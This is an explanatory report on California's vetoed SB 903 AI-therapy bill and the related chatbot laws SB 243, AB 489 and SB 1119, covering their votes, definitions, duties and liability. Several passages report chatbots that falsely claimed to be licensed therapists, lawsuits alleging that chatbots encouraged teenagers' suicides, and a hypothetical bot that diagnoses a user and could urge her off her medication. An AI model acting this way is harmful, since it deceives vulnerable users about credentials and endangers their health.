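# California's SB 903 and the state's earlier AI chatbot and health laws

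## What SB 903 proposed and what happened to it

SB 903 was a California bill to keep artificial intelligence from acting as a psychotherapist. It would have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy and required a licensed mental health professional to review and approve clinical work that AI did in therapy, such as diagnosing a client or drawing up a treatment plan. The Legislature passed it in August 2026 with one vote against, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. California already had two related laws from 2025. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and AB 489 forbids developers to let an AI system pass for a licensed health professional.

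### Where the bill came from

Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat who had also written SB 243, introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026. In a press release, *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, he justified the bill by saying that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers and that more and more people were turning to chatbots instead. He added that companies had begun to market "AI Therapists" such as Therabot, Wysa and TherapistGPT to them. Padilla modeled the bill on Illinois's 2025 law against AI therapy and gave it the same title, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act.

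Both acts are based on the idea that therapy is licensed work. In California, nobody may practise psychology or claim to be a psychologist without a licence from the state's Board of Psychology. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counsellors and educational psychologists. Both boards are part of the Department of Consumer Affairs. Applicants must have the required education and supervised experience and pass examinations. Once they are licensed, the board takes complaints about them from the public and can discipline them.

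The boards also have some power over unlicensed people. According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the board's executive officer can fine an unlicensed practitioner up to $5,000. If the board has probable cause to believe that someone is advertising services without a licence, it can order that person to stop and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. This last power suggests that legislators had human practitioners in mind, since a chatbot has no licence to revoke and usually no telephone number.

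### The software in question

People seek emotional support from different kinds of software. General AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are designed for almost any task, but many people use them for emotional support because they are largely free, available at any hour and require no insurance forms. No licensed professional oversees those conversations. In *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, an article for the news organisation CalMatters, Ibarra (2026) cited estimates that one in eight teenagers and young adults turns to chatbots for mental health help, and OpenAI's own figure that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week share thoughts of suicide. OpenAI has said that in such cases it recommends professional help and directs people to crisis lines.

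A companion chatbot is meant to provide a relationship. California's legal definition covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those that only do customer service. *SB 903* (2026), by staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, uses Replika as its example. Replika's users design an avatar and choose what kind of relationship they have with it, and some become intensely attached. Other services, such as Character.AI, let people talk to invented characters, including invented therapists. Ibarra described a character named "Psychologist" that offers advice and reassurance and describes its own expression softening, with a notice in smaller type to treat everything as fiction.

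Purpose-built therapy apps are older and more modest. Woebot and Wysa take users through cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment that teaches people to notice and revise unhelpful patterns of thought. Woebot, launched in 2017, used pre-written replies that clinicians could vet. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reviews the evidence. In a small study of 70 college students, two weeks with Woebot reduced symptoms of depression. Across preliminary studies of such apps, the benefit was about half what the same therapy usually achieves with a human therapist. Woebot's maker closed the consumer app in 2025, when it had about 1.5 million users, because of difficulties with federal marketing authorisation and competition from systems like ChatGPT.

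These products are hard to classify. The Senate staff wrote that apps like Wysa make no medical claims, while the Assembly staff described the same apps as designed to provide clinical therapy. California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of what its maker calls it, so a general assistant that remembers its users may well qualify. The classification mattered for SB 903 because the bill's advertising ban covered only companion chatbots, while its rules on clinical work covered all AI.

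### What was in it

GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, carries the full enrolled text of 4 September, which is the final wording that both houses passed and that goes to the governor. Generally, anyone providing psychotherapy could have used AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, or for supplementary support, such as preparing progress notes. Using AI to record or transcribe a session would have required the client's informed consent. Nobody could have advertised or purported to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. In therapy and in triage, AI would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, generate diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions or mental states, or decide how urgently someone needs care. The rule on communicating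 with clients had an exception for tools that the federal Food and Drug Administration has cleared for that use and that comply with federal health privacy law. AI use in therapy records would have had to comply with the state's medical privacy law, and companies could not have sold therapy data, or trained models on it, in breach of any existing law. The licensing boards would have enforced these rules and could have sought injunctions. The bill did not cover religious counselling, peer support, public self-help material that does not purport to be psychotherapy, training simulations, or academic or nonprofit research.

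These rules would have formed a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code, beginning at section 4989.80. The chapter's only direct textual link to the 2025 laws was its definition of "companion chatbot", which referred to SB 243's definition in section 22601. Padilla agreed to add that cross-reference in July. SB 903 did not amend SB 243 or AB 489, so the veto left both unchanged. If Newsom had signed the bill, companies would have had to comply with all three laws.

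### From introduction to veto

A California bill goes through committees and then a vote of the full membership in one house, and repeats the process in the other. If the second house changes the wording, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step known as concurrence. LegiScan's *CA SB903*, another tracking page, gives the dates and recorded votes:

| Date (2026) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
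| 21 January | Padilla introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 19 May | Senate passes it | 39–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly privacy committee approves it with amendments | 14–1 |
| 30 August | Assembly passes it | 74–1 |
| 31 August | Senate concurs in the Assembly's changes | 40–0 |
| 9 September | Bill reaches the governor | |
| 30 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Some accounts of SB 903 differ from the record on the bill's timing and the Assembly vote. It is often taken for an August bill because the press noticed it then. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) presented it as a new proposal on 6 August, the same day KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers Push To Regulate AI 'Therapists'* (2026) appeared. The Senate had passed the bill more than eleven weeks earlier, and the Assembly's fiscal committee had just placed it on its suspense file, a holding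 list for bills that would cost the state money. Padilla's release on final passage, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4, but the recorded tally is 74 to 1, with four members absent.

Legislators also amended the bill four times, so descriptions of it vary depending on when they were written. The January proposal would have barred anyone from offering or advertising therapy in California unless a licensed professional was responsible for the care, and it would have let the Department of Consumer Affairs impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The enrolled text, which Newsom vetoed, was narrower. It contained no such penalty, and its advertising ban covered only psychotherapy through companion chatbots.

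SB 903 was one of dozens of AI and privacy bills that the Legislature passed on the last day of its session. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them, and any bill he did not act on would have become law without his signature. SB 903 therefore failed only because he vetoed it. He signed AB 1979, a broader bill on AI in health facilities and medical offices, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

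The Legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, which takes 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. SB 903 had passed with 74 votes in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. But overrides are rare, and voting for a bill is politically much easier than defying the governor over it. LegiScan's history ends on the day of the veto, with the Senate's consideration of the veto still pending.

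### Supporters and opponents

In California politics, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organisation that asks a legislator to carry the bill and then campaigns for it. SB 903 had four sponsors. Two were professional bodies, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Psychological Association. The others were the California Behavioral Health Association, whose member agencies employ thousands of mental health workers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers.

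The union came in late. Padilla's January release names only the other three, but by April committee staff were listing all four. (The Senate business committee's analysis also twice lists the state's Board of Psychology as a co-sponsor. That looks like a slip: the same document names the usual four elsewhere, and the Senate privacy committee's analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 903 (Padilla)*, has the board as a supporter.)

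Padilla summed up the bill's principle at both Senate and final passage by saying that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals, "but it cannot be the professional itself". The sponsors argued for the bill mostly on safety grounds. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, head of the California Behavioral Health Association, told lawmakers that chatbots can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis. As CalMatters reported, Padilla and his supporters also wanted to protect licensed professionals from displacement by AI, and the union was already fighting the health system Kaiser Permanente over automated screening of mental health patients. The sponsors therefore had their own interest in the bill, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

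The opponents on the Assembly committee's list of 1 July were the technology association TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, the telehealth companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare, and ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group. All had registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would have dropped their opposition in return for changes. ATA Action (2026) told the Assembly's business committee in June that it was "broadly supportive of the intent". Among the licensing boards, the Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted amendments before it would give full support, and the Medical Board of California was neutral, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

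Opponents worried mainly about the bill's effect on clinics and made little effort to defend chatbots that pose as therapists. Teladoc argued that licensed providers should decide which AI tools suit their patients. Robert Boykin, TechNet's California director, complained of a "clinician bottleneck". He said that every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers, and that the bill would hold up software that assesses new patients and gets them into treatment faster.

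The hospitals and doctors raised a different objection. In a joint statement to the Assembly's privacy committee, they argued that psychotherapy by AI is "already prohibited under existing licensure and scope of practice laws", since those laws forbid anyone without the right licence to provide or advertise the service. In their view, the core of SB 903 duplicated existing law, and the bill would mainly have restricted useful screening and scheduling tools. The psychologists' and family therapists' associations, writing to the same committee, pointed to the "AI Therapists" that companies were already advertising to Californians.

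## What the companion chatbot law already required

Before SB 903, SB 243 was the California law that dealt most directly with chatbots people confide in. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) added six short sections to the Business and Professions Code, numbered 22601 to 22606. None of them contains the words "therapy", "diagnosis" or "treatment", and "mental health" appears only once, in an exception for video games. Legislators were chiefly concerned that users would mistake a chatbot for a person and that a chatbot would make a suicidal user worse.

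### Which chatbots count

Software must meet four conditions to count as a companion chatbot. It must be an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce its output. People must be able to use it in ordinary language. Its replies must be adaptive and human-like. And it must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

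The first two conditions exclude almost no chatbot now on the market. The third might exclude an app with scripted replies, such as Woebot, though a court could decide that choosing replies to suit the user makes the app adaptive enough.

The fourth is the hardest to interpret. The statute does not define "social needs". Human-like features and a lasting relationship follow the word "including", so it is unclear whether a chatbot must have both or whether they are just examples of how it might meet those needs. A summary by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims joins the two with "or", but the statute uses "and". On the firm's looser reading, a bot with a name and a warm manner could qualify even if it stored nothing about a user after the conversation ended.

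The word "capable" makes the definition broad. New York passed a similar law earlier in 2025, but its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and ask unsolicited questions. California's definition mentions neither, which makes it slightly broader, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The technology site Built In lists ChatGPT as a possible companion chatbot alongside Character.AI and Replika, since people can use it for personal conversation. While the bill was still pending, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the law might even cover a bank's bot that helps customers manage stress, or a study bot that encourages struggling students, even if companionship is only a secondary purpose.

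The broadest of the law's three exceptions is for bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance. An airline's refund bot is clearly exempt. ChatGPT probably isn't, because although a great many people use it as a productivity tool, it has other uses too.

The law exempts a video game character only if its replies stay on the subject of the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else outside the game. For example, an innkeeper who sells potions loses the exemption if it can also talk with players about their troubles at home.

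The last exception covers stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, provided the device does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. Older smart speakers that set timers and play music easily qualify, but a speaker running a current conversational model could lose the exemption if it stores details about its owner between conversations.

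None of SB 243's exceptions is for health care, so providing therapy or having clearance from the Food and Drug Administration does not exempt a product. An app that uses generative AI, remembers its users and talks to them sympathetically about their lives is very likely a companion chatbot under the law.

A later law, signed on 10 September 2026, bans the manufacture and sale of toys containing companion chatbots until 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It adds a definition of "toy" to the definitions in section 22601 but does not change the definition of "companion chatbot" or its three exceptions.

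### Who has to comply

The duties in SB 243 fall on the "operator", meaning any person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A platform is anything that allows users to engage with companion chatbots. As Bass, Berry & Sims pointed out, this covers more than developers. A start-up that adds a persona to another company's model is an operator even if it trained nothing. The law sets no minimum size or revenue and applies based on the user's location, so a company in Texas or Estonia has to comply if it serves Californians.

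A clinic that gives its patients such a chatbot for use between appointments would also seem to be an operator. It is less clear whether a company that supplies the underlying model is an operator when another company runs the service that users see.

### What an operator must do

| Duty | Trigger | Required act | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Notify the user, clearly and conspicuously, that it is artificial | 1 January 2026 |
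| Suicide and self-harm protocol | Letting a companion chatbot engage with users at all | Maintain a protocol, publish its details online, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service | 1 January 2026 |
| Suitability warning | Offering the platform | Tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | 1 January 2026 |
| Duties to known minors | The operator knows the user is a minor | Disclose that the user is talking to AI, send reminders every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content | 1 January 2026 |
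| Annual report | Each year | Report crisis referrals and protocols to the Office of Suicide Prevention | 1 July 2027 |

The law's text gives a date only for the reports. The other duties follow California's default rule, under which most laws signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next. Bass, Berry & Sims gives the same dates.

The AI notice depends on an objective test of whether a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If the service already labels its chatbot plainly enough to prevent that, the operator does not have to give adults any further notice. It must give one if, for example, a character has a human name and photograph and insists that it is a real person. The law sets no interval for repeating the notice to adults, so it is unclear whether a single notice on the first day is enough for someone who is still talking to the same character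 two months later.

An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. An operator without a protocol is therefore in breach from the first conversation, even if nobody has mentioned suicide. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. Operators can largely decide the rest of the design. They don't need the state's approval, and the law sets no standard for how reliably the system must recognise that a user is in danger.

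The law is also unclear about how much the chatbot may say about suicide. The annual report has to describe protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", which suggests that legislators expected the chatbot to drop the subject and send the user to a hotline. But the duty itself concerns "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", a phrase the law does not define. It could mean only material that encourages suicide, or also include a sympathetic question about why the user feels suicidal. A cautious company would probably cut the conversation short, which may not be best for the user.

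SB 243's requirements for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is under 18, and the law doesn't require operators to find out users' ages. The operator must tell users it knows are minors that the chatbot is AI. During continuing conversations, it must also send them a notification at least every three hours, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder is on "by default", which implies that someone can turn it off, though the law does not specify who.

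The sexual content rule is similarly loose. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or from directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Written erotic role-play does not clearly fall under either category. Padilla tried to close that gap with another bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), which would have covered sexually explicit material of any kind and replaced "reasonable measures" with a flat duty to prevent it. TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that a single failure could then make a company liable, however careful it had been, and that nobody had yet been able to see how SB 243 worked in practice. SB 300 passed the Senate 38–0, but on 30 August 2026 the Assembly moved it to the inactive file, where it stayed.

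SB 300's operative text required "actual knowledge" that a user was underage, which is hardly different from SB 243's "knows". Even the bill's supporters were confused about this. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, praised the bill for covering companies that had good reason to think a user was underage, and the bill's official digest described it the same way.

The reports go to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which is part of the state's Department of Public Health. Each operator must state how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The reports may contain only this information, and they may not include personal information. The office must post data from them on its website. The first reports are due in 2027 and will cover referrals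 made in 2026.

Those numbers will be hard to interpret because operators do not have to report how many users they have or how many of those users talked about suicide. A low count could mean that few users were suicidal or that the software missed most of those who were. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name any.

### Who can sue

The chapter creates a private right of action, so anyone who suffers "injury in fact" (actual and concrete harm) because an operator broke one of these rules can sue. They can seek a court order to stop the violation, damages, and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. The chapter does not assign enforcement to a state agency.

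Damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Someone who proves ten violations would get $10,000 if their losses were $2,000, or $50,000 if their losses were $50,000. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company never sends a 15-year-old the three-hour reminder, a court could treat that as one violation or as dozens. The difference in damages would be very large for a service with many young users.

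The harm also has to result from a breach of SB 243 itself. A chatbot's bad advice is not a breach, so a person harmed by it would have to rely on another law. SB 243 allows this because its duties and remedies add to those in other laws.

### An adult with depression

By March 2026, California's companion chatbot law required companies to have a suicide protocol in place and publish its details before anyone started chatting. Their apps had to tell users, including adults, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. If a character could pass for a real person, the app also had to tell users that they were talking to AI.

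Over the next three weeks she writes that she is sleeping badly, has lost interest in her work and feels worthless. The chatbot asks how long this has been going on and how bad it is. It tells her she seems to have depression. It teaches her to write down her gloomiest thoughts and look for evidence against them, and each evening it asks how the exercise went. A therapist using cognitive behavioural therapy would do much the same.

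SB 243 requires nothing of the company during these three weeks beyond the notices it has already given. Depression alone does not count as an expression of suicidal thoughts, so the company does not have to refer her to anyone. Because she is an adult, it does not have to remind her to take breaks. No licensed professional has to read the conversation, and the company does not have to check whether the diagnosis is right or the exercises are suitable.

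In the fourth week she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. The protocol now applies, so the company must show her a notification referring her to a crisis service and have safeguards meant to prevent the chatbot from answering with suicide or self-harm content. But SB 243 doesn't require the company to end the conversation, alert a person or find out whether she contacted the service. The chatbot can go back to asking about her exercises the following evening. The company will count the referral in its first annual report in 2027.

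If the notification never appeared and she then hurt herself, she might have a good claim under SB 243, provided she could show that the missing referral contributed to the harm. If the notification appeared on time but the chatbot had earlier persuaded her to stop taking her antidepressants, she would have no claim under SB 243 for that advice. SB 243 does not prevent a chatbot from conducting what amounts to therapy if the company makes the required disclosures and handles talk of suicide properly. Other laws limit what the chatbot may call itself.

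### New rules for minors from 2027

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025). It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including offering a child mental health therapy without the direct supervision of a licensed or credentialed professional. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors and promised to work on another one the next year. In *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Lima-Strong (2025) judged that he had largely taken the technology companies' side.

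SB 1119 followed, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. AB 1064's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote it with Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Its short title is Adam's Law, evidently after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose case against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him.

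SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot by referring to section 22601, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The bill has its own definition of "operator", which excludes colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use and employers that provide one only to their staff. Most of the bill's duties apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots.

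It also replaces SB 243's reliance on what the operator already knows about a user's age. Operators must either determine users' ages, mainly from the age information that phone operating systems and app stores will pass on, or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Those protections include more than a reminder every three hours. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them. By default, a child can use the operator's companion chatbots for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. Memory of past conversations is also off by default, with some allowances for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either give the child a direct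 connection to a crisis line or notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless notifying the parent would put the child at serious risk.

SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioural health. Chatbots are exempt if they are designed for that purpose, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration as medical devices and covered by federal health privacy law. The chatbot also must not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support or discourage the child from taking health worries to a professional or a suitable adult. If the user in Fresno were 15, the company would have to try to prevent the diagnosis and the nightly exercises.

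Independent auditors will check whether operators comply. Each operator must be audited by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary, while the Attorney General will get a more detailed one and can obtain the whole report for cause.

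SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and a separate bill about AI auditors determines which one applies. That bill became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Assuming it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as most new laws do, the shorter version applies. That version omits the requirement, mentioned in SB 1119's digest, that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

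Children who suffer actual harm can sue, and parents can sue on their behalf. WilmerHale found no such right in the session's other new AI and privacy laws. Plaintiffs can recover actual damages, but SB 1119 has no $1,000 minimum, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious emotional distress. An earlier version, still on the bill's page at CalMatters (2026), would also have allowed punitive damages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

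SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors but gives no date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027. The new protections for children, including the right to sue over them, begin on 1 July. For the six months between, neither law will require the three-hour reminders or the measures against sexual content. Minors will still have the AI notice and the suicide protocol, which SB 243 provides for users of any age. The gap looks like a drafting oversight, since nobody seems to have argued for weaker protection during those months.

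From July, SB 1119 could also affect some adults. An operator that chooses not to determine its users' ages must give all of them the children's protections, including the measures against diagnosis and treatment. The 40-year-old in Fresno could therefore lose her evening exercises on such a service.

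## What the health care laws already required

A person who did what the chatbot did for the woman in Fresno would almost certainly need a licence. California has restricted both the work therapists do and the names they use for themselves since long before there were laws about chatbots. In 2025, AB 489 extended the restrictions on names to AI, but not the restrictions on the work. A company therefore faces little legal risk under AB 489 if it keeps its chatbot from using the restricted names.

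### Therapy without a licence

*Therapy and coaching* (Caldwell, 2024) describes two protections in California law. Title protection reserves titles such as "Licensed Clinical Social Worker" for people who hold the licence. Practice protection reserves the work itself, so someone who treats mental illness without a licence can't avoid the law by calling the sessions coaching or consulting.

The psychology law, *California Statutes § 2903* (California Legislature), defines the practice of psychology as offering any service that applies psychological principles and methods to understand, predict or influence behaviour, and it names counselling and psychotherapy among those methods. Family therapists, clinical social workers and professional clinical counsellors have similar laws, which are quoted side by side in *License, Certification, or Registration*, a guide from Sentio, a university that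 trains family therapists. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), a general medical law also makes it an offence to diagnose or treat anyone's mental condition without a licence, punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both.

Taken literally, these definitions would cover many ordinary acts of kindness. Caldwell points out that states have no interest in prosecuting hairdressers and bartenders who use a little psychology on their customers. States usually consider whether someone is assessing, diagnosing or treating mental illness. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Discussion of the Practices of Life Coaching and Pastoral Counseling* (2022), no government body regulates life coaches, but they still may not do the work that the board licenses. The board's rules exempt people who work in schools, government bodies and charitable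 nonprofits.

By Caldwell's test, the chatbot in Fresno did a therapist's work, since it assessed the woman, diagnosed her and treated her.

### Why it was unclear whether this covered software

The licensing laws govern what a "person" may do. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it can't hold a licence and no board can fine it. The company behind it usually is a legal person, but it can argue that it sells software and does not practise psychology.

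The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 2903* (2023), an earlier version of the psychology law, gives that argument some support because it defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship". A company could say that its users have no professional relationship with anyone. It could compare its app to a self-help book, which can teach a reader to question gloomy thoughts without making the publisher a psychologist. A licensing board could reply that, unlike a book, the app asks a user how long she has been sleeping badly and then tells her that she seems to be depressed.

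The laws on titles raised a similar problem. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2902*, people claim to be psychologists when they present themselves to the public under certain titles. If a character on Character.AI calls itself a psychologist, the company has not claimed to be one, and a user may have created the character.

Staff of the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, one of the main boards, wrote in May 2025 that the board could take action against an individual for unlicensed practice, "but not a business". But the board's rule on fines, *California Code of Regulations Section 1886.10* (California Board of Behavioral Sciences), lets its executive officer fine "persons" as defined in section 302(d) of the Business and Professions Code, and that definition appears to include companies as well as individuals.

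Legislative staff disagreed about how much existing law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) described a "regulatory gap" because no statute expressly stopped AI from impersonating a health professional. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) reported "uncertainty" about whether the title laws applied to AI programs or their makers, but accepted that one could read existing law as already covering the conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought that existing law prohibited false claims to a qualification, and that AB 489 would make it "crystal clear" that the prohibition included AI.

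Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a January 2025 advisory, which the Assembly staff quoted, that only humans can hold a medical licence and that state law "does not allow delegation of the practice of medicine to AI". This warning is useful for a hospital that wants software to make its doctors' decisions, but less so against a company that employs no doctors and denies practising medicine.

Companies that lied faced more legal risk, because California has several laws against deception. Misleading advertising is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. A 2018 law, SB 1001, also forbids passing off a bot as a human online to sell people something or influence their vote. But a company that openly sold an "AI therapist" had an obvious defence under that law, because it had told customers the product was AI.

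### Who is liable under AB 489

Legislators had in mind chatbots that falsely claimed to be licensed professionals. Character.AI hosted a character called "Therapist" that introduced itself as a licensed and certified counsellor with training in cognitive behavioural therapy. Psychologists from the California Psychological Association tested a similar bot and found that it failed to respond properly to talk of suicide. Two families had also sued Character.AI. According to a later account by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one suit was brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024, and alleged that a chatbot had claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.

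Newsom signed AB 489 on 11 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Medical Association and the state council of the Service Employees International Union sponsored it. It passed the Assembly 79–0, and nobody registered opposition. By sponsoring AB 489, the Medical Association supported some regulation of AI in health care, but it opposed SB 903 the following year.

*Assembly Bill No. 489* (California Legislature, 2025) covers any AI system, not only companion chatbots, and every profession under the state's healing arts laws, including dentistry and nursing. It applies to a system's advertising and its "functionality", which presumably includes what the system tells users.

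Those who "develop" or "deploy" the system are responsible, but AB 489 defines neither word. A start-up that builds a therapy app and offers it to the public does both. If one company supplies the underlying model and another builds the app, both may be liable, although the supplier could argue that it developed only a component.

AB 489 does not mention knowledge or intent. Read literally, it holds a company in breach if its chatbot falsely claims to have a psychology degree, even if the company's engineers had instructed it never to do so. That is a demanding standard for software whose replies are not written in advance.

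A user who writes a "Psychologist" character on someone else's platform is a harder case. The user may have deployed the character, but the platform runs it and can remove it, so a board would have more reason to pursue the platform.

### The rule on protected titles

AB 489 makes the existing bans on using "specified terms, letters, or phrases" to imply a health care licence enforceable against developers and deployers. It does not list the forbidden words, so a company has to check each profession's licensing laws to find out what its chatbot may not call itself.

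For psychologists, section 2902 lists words including "psychology", "psychologist", "psychotherapy" and "psychotherapist". It also covers anyone who claims to be trained, experienced or expert in psychology. *California Code of Regulations Section 1811* (California Board of Behavioral Sciences) lets therapists licensed by that board use the word "psychotherapist" in their advertising too. For family therapists, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 4980* lists the titles "marriage, family, child, domestic, or marital consultant", abbreviations such as "L.M.F.T." and "any similar titles".

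A character named "Psychologist" that gives life advice would therefore seem to break the rule. An app that advertises "AI psychotherapy" would too, unless its maker could persuade a court that the phrase did not imply a licence.

AB 489 makes the bans on unlicensed use of professional titles enforceable against AI companies, but it does not mention the bans on unlicensed practice. The chatbot in Fresno never used a professional title, so AB 489 did not prohibit it from telling the woman that she seemed to have depression. If that was unlawful, it violated the older licensing acts, which may not cover software.

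### The rule on implying a licensed human

A separate rule forbids any term, letter or phrase that implies that the care, advice, reports or assessments come from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". A natural person is a human being rather than a company.

A chatbot can break this rule without using a protected title. Assemblymember Mia Bonta, the bill's author, gave the example of a "nurse advice" chat box, saying people should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse is answering. An app would also break the rule if it told a user that "our clinical team has read your answers and thinks you have an anxiety disorder" when no clinician had read them.

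Both rules cover words and letters but not pictures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff were worried about social media advertisements in which lifelike avatars pass for medical experts. An avatar in a white coat might mislead people without ever mentioning a qualification, but the coat is probably not a "term, letter, or phrase".

Under AB 489, a chatbot must not imply that it has a licence, but it does not have to tell people that it lacks one. The rule is stricter for human associates, who have finished their degrees but are still gaining supervised experience. According to Sentio, they must tell each client before treatment starts that they are unlicensed and under supervision.

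The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* describes a much broader law. According to the board, nobody may use AI to give health advice while "allowing it to be understood" that a licensed professional is giving it, and even "clinical terminology" can be a violation if it makes a consumer believe the AI is acting as a licensed provider. The board also tells psychologists they must label AI-generated material, check it before using it, and never let AI substitute for their own diagnosis or treatment decisions.

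AB 489 does not include most of those duties for psychologists. The board may be able to derive them from its general power to discipline licence holders for negligence or unprofessional conduct, but it cannot use that power against a software company with no licence. On clinical terminology, a court would start from the statute, and a chatbot can discuss "cognitive distortions" at length without implying that it is a licensed human.

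### Counting violations and finding the right board

Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. If a chatbot calls itself a psychologist in 40 messages, that is apparently 40 violations. The count is less clear for an advertisement that a million people see, which could be one use or a million.

AB 489 sets no fines of its own. Any fine depends on the existing penalties for the profession in question, such as the Board of Behavioral Sciences' fines of up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice. AB 489 also lacks a private right of action like the one in SB 243, so a user misled by an AI presented as a psychologist would have to sue under another law.

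The "appropriate" licensing board handles enforcement. With the approval of the director of Consumer Affairs, the board can ask a court for an injunction, and it keeps its existing powers. The Board of Psychology would deal with a chatbot that claimed to be a psychologist, the Board of Behavioral Sciences with one that claimed to be a family therapist, and the Medical Board with one that claimed to be a psychiatrist. Responsibility is less clear when a chatbot just calls itself a therapist. *Therapy Never Includes Sexual Behavior*, the California Department of Consumer Affairs' guide for patients, lists four boards that license and regulate therapists.

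The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 489* (2025) reported that the Medical Board and the boards for physical therapists, registered nurses and naturopathic doctors might see a significant increase in workload. It did not include the Board of Psychology or the Board of Behavioral Sciences in this group, even though therapy chatbots were the bill's most prominent examples. Staff at the Board of Behavioral Sciences said they did not know how often violations would occur.

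### "I am an AI therapist, not a human"

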